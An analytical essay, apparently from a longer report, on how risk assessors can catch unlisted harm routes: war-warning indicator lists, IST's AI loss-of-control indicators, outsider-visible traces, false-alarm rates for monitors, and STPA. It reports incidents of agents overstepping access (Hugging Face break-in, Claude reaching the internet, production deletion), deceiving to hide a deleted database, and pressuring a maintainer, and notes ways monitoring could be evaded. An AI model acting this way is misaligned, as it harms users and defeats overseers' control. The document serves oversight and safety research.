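DeepMind's reviewers could not have made this estimate because they read the company's safety case before listing their own routes. They recommend that future reviewers do their own analysis first, so that the developer's analysis doesn't influence them. This would also make the reviewers' list comparable with the developer's.

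Time is a harder constraint. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review took three months and appeared 11 months after the case, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the company's tests for AI research and misalignment, but judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

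A search can end early if it has found enough to change the decision. Many of the reviewers' main concerns came up in their first reading, and they think closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case quickly and ask for the missing analysis. If reviewers find no such problems on first reading, it is harder to know when to stop. A developer could use the standard that Lewis's group used for the Reactor Safety Study, and stop when new searchers, including some from other fields, no longer find routes that would at least double the overall risk. It would search again after a change in the model, its access or the known threats.

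A successful safeguard is another reason to search again. In the invented example, the unlisted route C has a probability of 2%. When route A's probability is 4%, finding C would not double the assessed risk, so a team using this rule could reasonably have stopped searching before finding it. Once the safeguard has cut A to 0.4%, finding C would multiply the assessed risk by about six.

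## Indicator lists and whether they catch other routes

A team that stops looking for new routes to a harm can still watch for signs that the harm is approaching. Intelligence agencies have worked this way since about 1948, when American analysts began listing what the Soviet Union would probably do before starting a war. They didn't need to know the Soviet plan, because almost any plan would involve moving troops and supplies. Several groups have recently made similar lists for AI systems that escape human control, where it is less obvious what the routes have in common.

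### How analysts build a list

Patton explains the method in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a 1959 CIA paper. Analysts first choose the event they want warning of, which for Patton was an attack by the Soviet Union or its allies. Then they work out what the attacker would have to do beforehand. Patton counts an action as an indicator only if it is major and the Soviets must take it before they are ready to fight.

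Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career on the staff that served the US government's warning committee, wrote a textbook on the subject in the early 1970s. The published version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), names three sources for an indicator list: logic and history, the enemy's military doctrine, and the enemy's behaviour in a recent crisis. Logic suggests that any army must supply its troops, move or alert them, and give the order to attack. Recent behaviour adds detail. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, American analysts refined their lists using what they had learned about Soviet mobilisation.

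The next step is to find signs that somebody could see. Patton wanted separate lists for different observers. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice closed subway stations and missing fire engines, which could confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations had reached a late stage.

Analysts then decide how much each indicator matters. Patton gave most weight to urgent and costly actions, because a government would be unlikely to take them unless it had decided on war. He also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations to the last moments before an attack. Grabo reports that most later lists dropped the stages because they could mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in May, but the Soviet Union took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt of 1956.

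Last, analysts set levels of warning. Patton proposed levels that rise from general unease, to a warning that war might be imminent if certain further actions followed, to a firm conviction that an attack was coming.

Patton also wanted analysts to work from several assumptions, including that an enemy might attack without the military strength Americans would consider necessary. Fourteen years later, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until its air force was strong enough.

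Grabo acknowledges that each crisis involves actions that nobody had listed. Even a major mobilisation involves only a small fraction of the listed actions, and analysts can expect to see only some of those. She writes that ticking off the items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She thinks the greatest benefit may come from writing a list, since this makes analysts study how an adversary would prepare.

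Grabo prefers a chronology. Analysts record every fact, rumour or oddity that might be connected with an attack, in the order things happened rather than the order reports arrived. They don't have to prove that the items are related or find a heading for them, so a chronology can include signs of an unlisted route. Somebody at OpenAI who had put the warnings of May, June and early July 2026 on one page might have taken them more seriously. But keeping a chronology takes a lot of time, which she thinks is the main reason few analysts do it.

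### Signs shared by several routes

Some indicators show that trouble is coming, while others help analysts work out what kind. In the 1960s, Ramsey and Boerner tried to measure how well indicators distinguish one kind of attack from another in *A Study in Indications Methodology*. They used a list of 123 indicators used by the National Indications Center, an American warning staff.

Five experienced judges scored 28 of the indicators against seven kinds of hostile action, including a surprise attack, a limited war, and a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant the indicator made that action much more credible, 0 meant it made no difference, and −2 meant much less credible. Ramsey and Boerner averaged the scores for eight indicators and compared the patterns. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation each had a distinctive pattern, but limited war and guerrilla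 warfare had very similar patterns.

The scores are only opinions, and the study did not test them against real attacks. It also left out how likely analysts were to detect each sign. But the chart is a good way to see which routes an indicator covers.

Ramsey and Boerner wanted indicators whose scores varied between kinds of attack, because analysts can use these to decide what to prepare for. A team worried about missing routes would rather have indicators that score well for every kind. In a simplified example with three kinds of attack, one of their indicators scores −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5. It would warn of the last two attacks but could not distinguish between them. The negative score is a danger, because an analyst who saw this indicator would worry less about the first attack.

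Analysts can go wrong by taking the absence of a sign as evidence that no attack is coming, when only some kinds of attack would produce that sign.

### The phones that stayed on

On the night before Hamas attacked in October 2023, Israel had an indicator list for raids from Gaza. Ilnai's (2024) investigation for the newspaper Israel Hayom, *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, describes how officers used it.

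The list was meant to warn of a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's elite commandos. Analysts assumed the raiders would first enter tunnels leading towards the border fence, where Israeli lookouts could not see them. Their phones, which Israel was monitoring, would lose contact with the network underground, so that loss of contact was the key sign.

On the evening of 6 October the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, saw dozens of Israeli SIM cards come into use at the same time across Gaza, most of them linked to the Nukhba. This was also a warning sign, but a weaker one, because earlier activations had turned out to be exercises. The intelligence officer of the army's Southern Command consulted the list and asked about the phones. The Shin Bet and Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, replied that the phones were still in range and the fighters were following their routine. The officer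 told his commander that the other side seemed more alert, but that he did not understand why.

The ordinary fighters were following their routine because no one had told them about the attack. They received the order at about four in the morning, during prayers, and crossed the border above ground about two and a half hours later, carrying their phones.

A rule from probability shows how much reassurance the phones should have given. The odds of a raid after seeing the phones on are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which compares how often phones stay on before a raid with how often they stay on when there is no raid:

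$$\frac{P(\text{raid}\mid\text{on})}{P(\text{no raid}\mid\text{on})}=\frac{P(\text{raid})}{P(\text{no raid})}\times\frac{P(\text{on}\mid\text{raid})}{P(\text{on}\mid\text{no raid})}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that phones always stay on when no raid is coming. If every raid uses tunnels, and the phones stay on in only 5% of raids, the ratio is 0.05 and seeing the phones on cuts the odds of a raid twentyfold. But if half of all raids go above ground with phones on, and the other half use tunnels as before, the phones stay on in 52.5% of raids and the odds only about halve. An officer who thought there was a 20% chance of a raid after seeing the SIM cards would lower it to about 1% in the first case and 12% in the second. An army might well ignore a 1% chance and act on a 12% one, so the decision could depend on whether the officer assumes that every raid uses tunnels.

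Ilnai relied largely on unnamed officers, and the army had not finished its own investigations when he published. The army summarised its findings in February 2025, faulting a wider belief that Hamas was deterred and could manage at most a limited raid. The following month, the Shin Bet published its own inquiry and acknowledged that it had obtained Hamas's invasion plan but had not treated it as a real threat. These findings fit Ilnai's account of a warning list designed for small raids, but the details about tunnels and phones still depend mainly on his sources.

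Other evidence did not depend on how the fighters would travel. A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas was rehearsing a large invasion, and the Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "imaginary". Lookouts reported convoys of armed men driving along the fence. One of Ilnai's sources said Hamas began with one truck, then sent ten, and eventually sent 30 every morning, until everyone was used to them. An indicator that measures departures from routine will miss an adversary who changes the routine slowly.

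False alarms did harm too. After a warning of an imminent attack earlier in 2023, the division's commander deployed special forces, helicopters and drones, but no attack came. He did not raise the alert on the night of 6 October.

### Seven indicators for AI

In February, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) applied the method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and drew on closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, interviews, and two crisis exercises. They want to anticipate a loss of control, in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

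The table pairs each of the seven proposed indicators with a route that would probably trigger it and one that probably would not. Some examples come from earlier incidents and others are hypothetical.

| Indicator | Would probably trigger it | Probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming: covertly pursuing a misaligned goal | An agent sabotages safety research while appearing to help | An agent makes an honest but disastrous coding error |
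| Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to escape control | An agent pressures a programmer into accepting malicious code | An attacker manipulates the model |
| Deception: creating false beliefs | An agent invents records to hide a mistake | A dispatch system sends ambulances to the wrong address without hiding anything |
| Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown or correction | An agent disables a shutdown script | People could switch a system off but depend on it too much |
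| Unauthorised resource acquisition: getting access beyond its limits | Agents break into Hugging Face | An employee gives a model too much access |
| Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong objective | A chatbot learns to please people instead of helping them | A model does exactly what a terrorist asks |
| Drift: gradually losing alignment | A model becomes less truthful as it learns from users' ratings | Institutions hand over more decisions to a model that never changes |

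All seven indicators describe something the AI system does. They might all miss a novice who made a biological weapon with an obedient model, or the hackers who persuaded Claude that they were testing defences. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues limit their framework to loss of control, so these cases fall outside its scope. But the loss of control they describe includes a "passive" form, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and none of the indicators measures what people do.

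Patton's definition is also stricter, because he listed actions that an enemy must take before a war, whereas the IST indicators are behaviours that could signal progress towards a loss of control. An AI system might cause a loss of control without showing most of these behaviours, so their absence is less reassuring. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that "unknown unknowns" dominate this risk and that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen.

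They also define six warning levels:

- Level 0: no indications in research, testing or real use.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: a consistent pattern of incidents in real use, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs that the behaviour is becoming more frequent or sophisticated.
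- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms.
- Level 5: a fundamental failure of control, with harm on a large scale.

In August the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied the scheme to three disclosures, including the break-in at Hugging Face. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet. In those runs Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions said the environment was simulated and offline, but it was misconfigured. In one case Claude published a software package that ran on 15 real systems belonging to people outside the test.

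The third disclosure came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own hacking tests. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

IST rated the incidents at Level 2, but its own criteria seem to support a higher rating. Two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3, and IST found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the British one. An incident described in the February report comes close to Level 4. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues linked this incident to three indicators, and it involved concealment and harm, but it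 was a single event.

Levels help only if different people would give the same incident the same rating. Under these criteria, a company that had agreed to halt work at Level 3 could decide that an incident did or did not reach that level.

### Traces that outsiders can see

AI companies hold much of the evidence for IST's indicators. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked what people outside those companies could detect. Their study, published in June by Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, draws on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations.

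The study begins with two threat models. In one, an agent escapes its environment and acquires resources for itself. In the other, an institution legitimately deploys an agent that then goes beyond its intended role. In the study, institutional misuse of this kind is the more urgent problem because it requires no new capability. In December 2025, for example, Amazon's cloud division gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

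From these models the study derives 12 observable traces and rates each for feasibility and value. Five of them show how much the coverage varies:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value | Route it might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post online | High | High | An agent that openly defies a user |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High | An escaped agent that relies on a commercial model |
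| Unexpected connections or copying between computers | Low without regulators' powers | High | An agent that spreads or breaks into other systems |
| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | An institution that gradually hands decisions to AI |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Any fast agent, including a harmless one |

The purchasing records come closest to covering a slow harm such as gradual disempowerment, because a ministry that replaced its analysts with agents would leave a trail of contracts even if every agent behaved perfectly. Bollinger and colleagues also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful and gradually give it authority they never meant to give, which someone can detect only by watching those people.

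The study calls traffic to the companies that run AI models the most reliable place to look, because advanced agents need a great deal of computing and a few large companies provide most of it. Monitoring this traffic works for an escaped agent that must call a commercial model from elsewhere, but not for one running entirely on someone's own hardware. It would probably also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI, where heavy use of OpenAI's models is normal. Their improvised communications through public file-sharing sites would have been a better clue.

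Bollinger and colleagues had not tested their traces on real incidents and wrote that none had been confirmed. Investigators could now test them on the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later and on the incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. They could check the records for which of the 12 traces appeared, when, and who could have seen them.

### Counting reports on X

The Loss of Control Observatory already monitors one of these traces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the project with funding from the AI Security Institute. Researchers collect AI conversations that people post on the social network X and look for cases where a system acted against its user's wishes. An early trial of the method found 698 incidents related to scheming among more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026.

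The numbers have since risen sharply. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the total for the year had passed 1,600 by late August.

It is hard to tell how much of the July rise came from changes in AI systems. If people ran twice as many agents, the number of cases could double while the rate stayed the same. News of the break-in at Hugging Face also came out that month and may have made people more likely to notice and post about odd behaviour. A count of cases per million agent sessions would be more useful, but only the companies know how many sessions there are.

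Counts also depend on how a case is defined. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR scored each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its role and how much it tried to hide. It judged that 25 cases involved some of both, and that in five the agent took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. A catalogue of 44 assessed cases and a count of 1,600 online reports can both be accurate, but only a long series compiled in the same way can show a trend.

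One advantage of the observatory over a list of expected behaviours is that its reports come from people who noticed something was wrong. But the researchers then search the reports for scheming, so they may discard strange events of other kinds. Users also cannot report what they never see, such as misbehaviour in a company's internal tests or by an agent that hides its actions well.

### Nine real alerts in a thousand

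In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), one of IST's three analysts argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. Better detectors would help, but when harm is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions and ten are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects network intrusions. In his example, 20 of a million records came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

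Covering more routes therefore produces more false alerts. If the company used seven independent indicators, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and investigated whenever any of them appeared, it would face about 7,000 false alerts instead of 1,000. Raising the threshold for each indicator would reduce that number, but the company would then miss more real cases.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose the company applies another, equally accurate detector to the 1,009 alerts. About eight of the nine real cases and one of the false ones would remain. But if both detectors mistake the same things for hacking, such as legitimate security work, hundreds of false alerts could remain. When a 2018 reorganisation moved intelligence gathering to the Gaza Division, some officers in Israel's Southern Command applied related reasoning to people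 and argued that warning work needed duplication.

False alerts are also a smaller problem where harm is more common. In Anthropic's review, six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. The same detector would probably have caught five of them and raised about 141 false alerts, which a small team could investigate in a week. Investigating a thousand alerts at 15 minutes each would take one person about six weeks, which is justified if the alternative is a catastrophe. Stopping a product or deploying an army in response to each of those alerts would be harder to justify.

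Staff who see mostly false alarms also learn to expect them. If one alert in a hundred is real, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99% of the time. The Foreign Office researcher who denied every year that war was coming was usually right in the same way. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, and the staff on call, who saw no need to stop the test, may have been following a rule of dismissing alerts that usually worked.

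Patton worried about turning warning into a calculation for a related reason. In the 1950s, people had suggested a machine that would add up coded information and display a "temperature" for the danger of war. He hesitated because much of the information was uncertain, and the weights assigned to it were even more so. He thought machines might eventually help find patterns, but did not believe they could issue warnings by themselves.

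### Indicators that do not depend on a route

Political scientists have had some success with very general indicators. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and his co-authors published a model of political instability based on events around the world from 1955 to 2003. It covered both civil wars and nonviolent collapses of democratic governments, which come about in different ways. The same four variables helped predict both: a country's regime type, its infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities.

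Two years in advance, the model distinguished countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable with more than 80% accuracy, without anyone having to predict which general would seize power or which region would rebel. Infant mortality is a rough measure of living standards and of how well a government functions, which could affect the chance of several kinds of crisis, even though it is not itself a step in a coup.

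False alarms are still a problem. Suppose three of 160 countries are heading for a crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the rest. It would probably flag two of the three, along with about 31 countries that will stay stable. Such a list can help a government decide where to send more analysts, but it contains too many false alarms to justify evacuating an embassy.

In 2020 Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and two colleagues found that the model was most accurate between 1995 and 2004, the period Goldstone's team had used to test it on new data, and did relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time. General indicators are less tied to one route than a list of preparations, but they can still go out of date.

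For AI, the nearest equivalents would be conditions that make many kinds of failure more likely. IST found three such conditions in all the incidents it examined in August: some safety classifiers were switched off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some way to reach the internet. These conditions would matter whether an agent was cheating on a test, pursuing a hidden goal or making a mistake. They would be of little use for detecting a novice who gets help with a weapon, or a society that slowly comes to depend on AI.

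AI also has no equivalent of the half-century of data behind Goldstone's model. IST identified its three conditions by looking only at runs that went wrong, much as scholars of surprise attack long concentrated on failed warnings. Goldstone and his co-authors avoided this mistake by comparing countries in crisis with stable ones. Anthropic could similarly compare its six affected runs with the other 141,000, although six cases would support only a rough estimate.

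## Working backwards from the loss

An indicator list depends on its authors' ideas about how a harm would begin. Engineers can instead start by agreeing which harms are unacceptable, then work out which situations would allow them, and only then ask what could cause those situations. The best-known method of this kind is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s.

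A fault tree also starts from the harm, but it is mostly used to find things that fail. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every component worked as designed. In one, the Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors, which was normal, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software therefore registered a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

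### From losses to scenarios

STPA therefore asks who or what can give commands in a system, and when a command would be dangerous. It has four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system list the losses they will not accept, such as deaths. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst outside conditions. A release of radioactive material is a hazard because a plant's engineers can control it. They cannot control the wind that carries it to a city.
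2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of who or what commands what, and what information comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it could create a hazard if somebody failed to give it, gave it at all, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it run too long or stop too soon.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask why each unsafe action might happen. Often the controller has a false belief about the system, as the lander's software did.

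Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning causes in the first step. They count a vehicle that is too close to an obstacle as a hazard, but not "brake failure", which is a cause. They warn that analysts who name a part this early can easily overlook less obvious causes later.

### A deleted cloud environment

The 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025 is a useful case because people disagree about its cause. The Financial Times first reported the story in early 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, these sources said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

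Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. It called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon wrote an internal report but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

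They don't need to settle it to use STPA. In a simplified analysis, the loss is that customers cannot use a service they rely on, and the hazard is that a live service lacks the systems it runs on. Managers set the rules for access, engineers give the agent tasks and permissions, and the agent sends commands to the cloud environment. Logs and alerts carry information back up. The third step then produces a table like this one, which covers two of the commands:

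| How the command could be unsafe | An engineer gives the agent access | The agent deletes an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent cannot repair an urgent fault | A hacked environment stays online |
| Given | The access extends to live systems the task does not involve | Customers are still using the environment |
| Wrong time or order | The agent gets access before anyone has checked its plan | The replacement is not ready |
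| Wrong duration | The agent keeps its access after the task ends | The deletion stops halfway |

Amazon and the newspaper's sources may both be correct. Amazon is describing the entry on the left of the row, and the sources are describing the entry on the right.

The fourth step is to ask why this happened. The engineer might not have known what the agent's permissions allowed. The agent might have judged a rebuild to be the quickest repair without considering that customers would lose the service in the meantime. Both explanations are guesses, but neither involves malice or deception. A test for scheming would probably have found nothing wrong with this agent. Bollinger and colleagues use the outage as an example of a system working as designed.

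This example, like the 9/11 Commission's, relies on hindsight. An analyst working beforehand would have had to consider the delete command along with every other command an agent can give.

### What analysts have found in AI companies

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines an agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to steal the company's code. The example comes from a published sketch of a safety case. In one loss scenario, the security team detects a theft in progress but delays shutting the agent down, because company leaders want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the agent gradually persuades a human auditor to trust it.

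No test of the model alone could reveal the first problem, because it lies in how the company makes decisions. But Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same things, and the safety case was not meant to cover everything.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to model a coding agent at a typical AI company. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could come too late if the warning was late or the company took too long to decide. They also used two related methods. With one, they looked for gaps in published policies and found that someone had the authority to expand a model's use, but no one was named who could reduce it. With the other, they examined how ordinary variation builds up. As an agent writes more of a company's code, its habits become part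 of the tests and standards that staff use to check its later work, so its mistakes become harder to notice.

The paper appeared in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's slow response to its own warnings fits the finding about late orders, but that finding is general enough to fit many incidents.

Aviation provides better evidence on whether STPA finds more than other methods. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists, along with experts from other agencies, applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and they learned what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after finishing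 their analysis.

Keeping the later events secret guards against hindsight, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the findings come largely from surveys of the participants, and nobody applied the method to a full certification project. A second team may also find new flaws whatever method it uses. STPA also depends on the people who use it. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) describe auditing a government-funded analysis that had disappointed its sponsor despite a "very talented" team.

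### Meta's outcomes

Meta described its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, as led by outcomes. The company listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, wrote threat scenarios that could lead to each one, and then asked whether a model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. This method links a capability to a harm before anyone decides how important the capability is.

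The outcomes were narrow, however, and all concerned cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons. One was an attack, automated end to end, that compromises a well-protected corporate network. Another was the spread of known weapons to people with limited skills. In STPA these would be causes, and the losses would be deaths or economic damage. The faulty ambulance dispatch system could kill 60 people without producing any outcome on Meta's list.

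Meta has since adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and used it to assess its Muse Spark model in April 2026. The newer framework is organised around threat models, tests and thresholds for release, much like those of other developers.

### Adding likelihoods

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a loss is. Engineers in the nuclear and space industries estimate that with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces sequences of events and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains why the standard method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system can also fail in ways that nobody included in the assessment.

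The proposal makes three changes. Assessors look for hazards using a taxonomy that covers the system's capabilities and knowledge, what its setting allows, and which parts of society it could affect. They then trace pathways from those features to harm. Finally, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The search is only partly outcome-based because it starts largely from the system's features. However, the taxonomy's section on society gives assessors a reason to consider emergency services even if no attacker is involved.

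Carlucci and colleagues doubt that the risk of loss of control can be quantified yet. There is no agreed way to divide it into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave. They decline even to rank their findings, because estimates based on public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Broad probability bands partly answer this objection, because a range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" makes the uncertainty explicit. A developer with limited staff also has to rank the findings somehow.

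### The scenarios come back

The main objection to STPA is that it ends with another list of scenarios, and people can leave things out of that list as easily as out of a threat model. The list also grows quickly. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts looked for causes of only the 110 they considered most important, and found 377 causal factors. They set aside the other 207, so a wrong judgement about priority could still leave a dangerous route unexamined.

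AI can help with the volume, but it also introduces problems. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model propose loss scenarios, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves and finds hazards that analysts normally ignore, such as a tampered system description that misdirects the whole analysis.

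The change of order still helps, mainly because of the third step. Nobody can list every reason an agent might delete a live environment, but the command itself can be unsafe in only four ways. Two commands give eight entries, and a reviewer can check that somebody has considered all eight.

A safeguard on the command can also prevent harm from causes nobody thought of. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which could stop a confused agent, a careless engineer or a saboteur. It will not stop all of them, since reviewers make mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

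A safeguard on a step that several routes share can reduce total risk more than a stronger safeguard on one route. In the invented example with routes A, B and C, blocking 90% of the risk from A cut the total from 6.9% to 3.4%. If all three routes depended on one command, a check that stopped only 60% of the command's dangerous uses would cut the total to about 2.8%. An attacker could not avoid the check by switching from A to C, and the check would cover C even if the developer did not know that C existed.

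This works only if the command is in the diagram. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a diagram of the intended design would have shown no link between them, and an analyst would have had no reason to ask what they might send each other. Mylius came closer by asking how an agent could misuse a file store, and found that the agent could leave itself notes that survived a memory wipe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure that helps reviewers find missing scenarios, but reviewers still need an accurate diagram.

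Some systems are hard to draw. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-related causes. They acknowledge that their work does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that no single controller governs. The Hugging Face attack involved several agents, and most accounts of gradual disempowerment describe systems with no single controller.

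### Losses that nobody lists

Omitting a loss does more damage than omitting a mechanism, because the analysis then leaves out every route that leads only to that loss. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders, such as managers, regulators or customers, choose the losses. Mylius lists six for an AI company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. None of these is loss of life, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security.

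Carlucci and colleagues also take the developer's point of view and treat loss of life as a loss to society, outside the system they are studying. They draw the boundary there because a wider one would make the analysis too diffuse to produce clear requirements. But a company that kept to this boundary could examine every command its staff and agents give without asking whether any of them might contribute to 50 deaths.

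Such a gap is at least easy to see, whereas finding a missing mechanism usually takes an expert. The handbook's sample list of losses has eight entries in ordinary language, and someone who knew nothing about neural networks would notice if deaths were missing.

Working backwards from a loss is harder when people disagree about whether it is a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, as they do about an aeroplane that could crash. There is no such agreement about a ministry that hands most of its decisions to AI, which some of its staff would call a loss of human control and others would call efficiency. If the second group writes the list of losses, nobody will analyse how this one could happen.

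Small harms raise the same difficulty. Amazon called the December outage "an extremely limited event". Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal Amazon document about later outages originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. A company that lists only major outages as losses would have little reason to check whether the minor ones had a common cause.

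## Preparing for consequences whatever their cause

A hospital with a backup generator can keep its ventilators running through a power cut even if nobody predicted the cause. Preparations like this don't need a threat model, so they can reduce harm that arrives by routes an assessment missed or dismissed. Before 2020 Britain had some preparations of this kind, but its pandemic planning depended heavily on one cause, influenza.

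### The wrong pandemic

In 2019 an international index ranked the UK second in the world for health security. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The UK government's 2019 risk assessment had two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease. In one, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the other, a different new disease made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based the second scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. COVID-19, also a coronavirus disease, had killed about 167,000 people in the UK by November 2021, more than 800 times the number in the second scenario.

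Officials had considered new coronaviruses but discounted a pandemic because they assumed that none would spread widely. The expert committee behind the scenario thought an outbreak of that size was likely, but warned that it could not estimate anything beyond that. In 2016 officials rehearsed a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and identified questions about quarantine and self-isolation that came up again in 2020.

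Under the two scenarios, nobody had planned to test people and trace their contacts on the scale of a pandemic. The influenza plan treated mass illness as unavoidable, so it dealt with coping rather than stopping the spread. The smaller scenario assumed basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In March 2020 the government stopped testing in the community.

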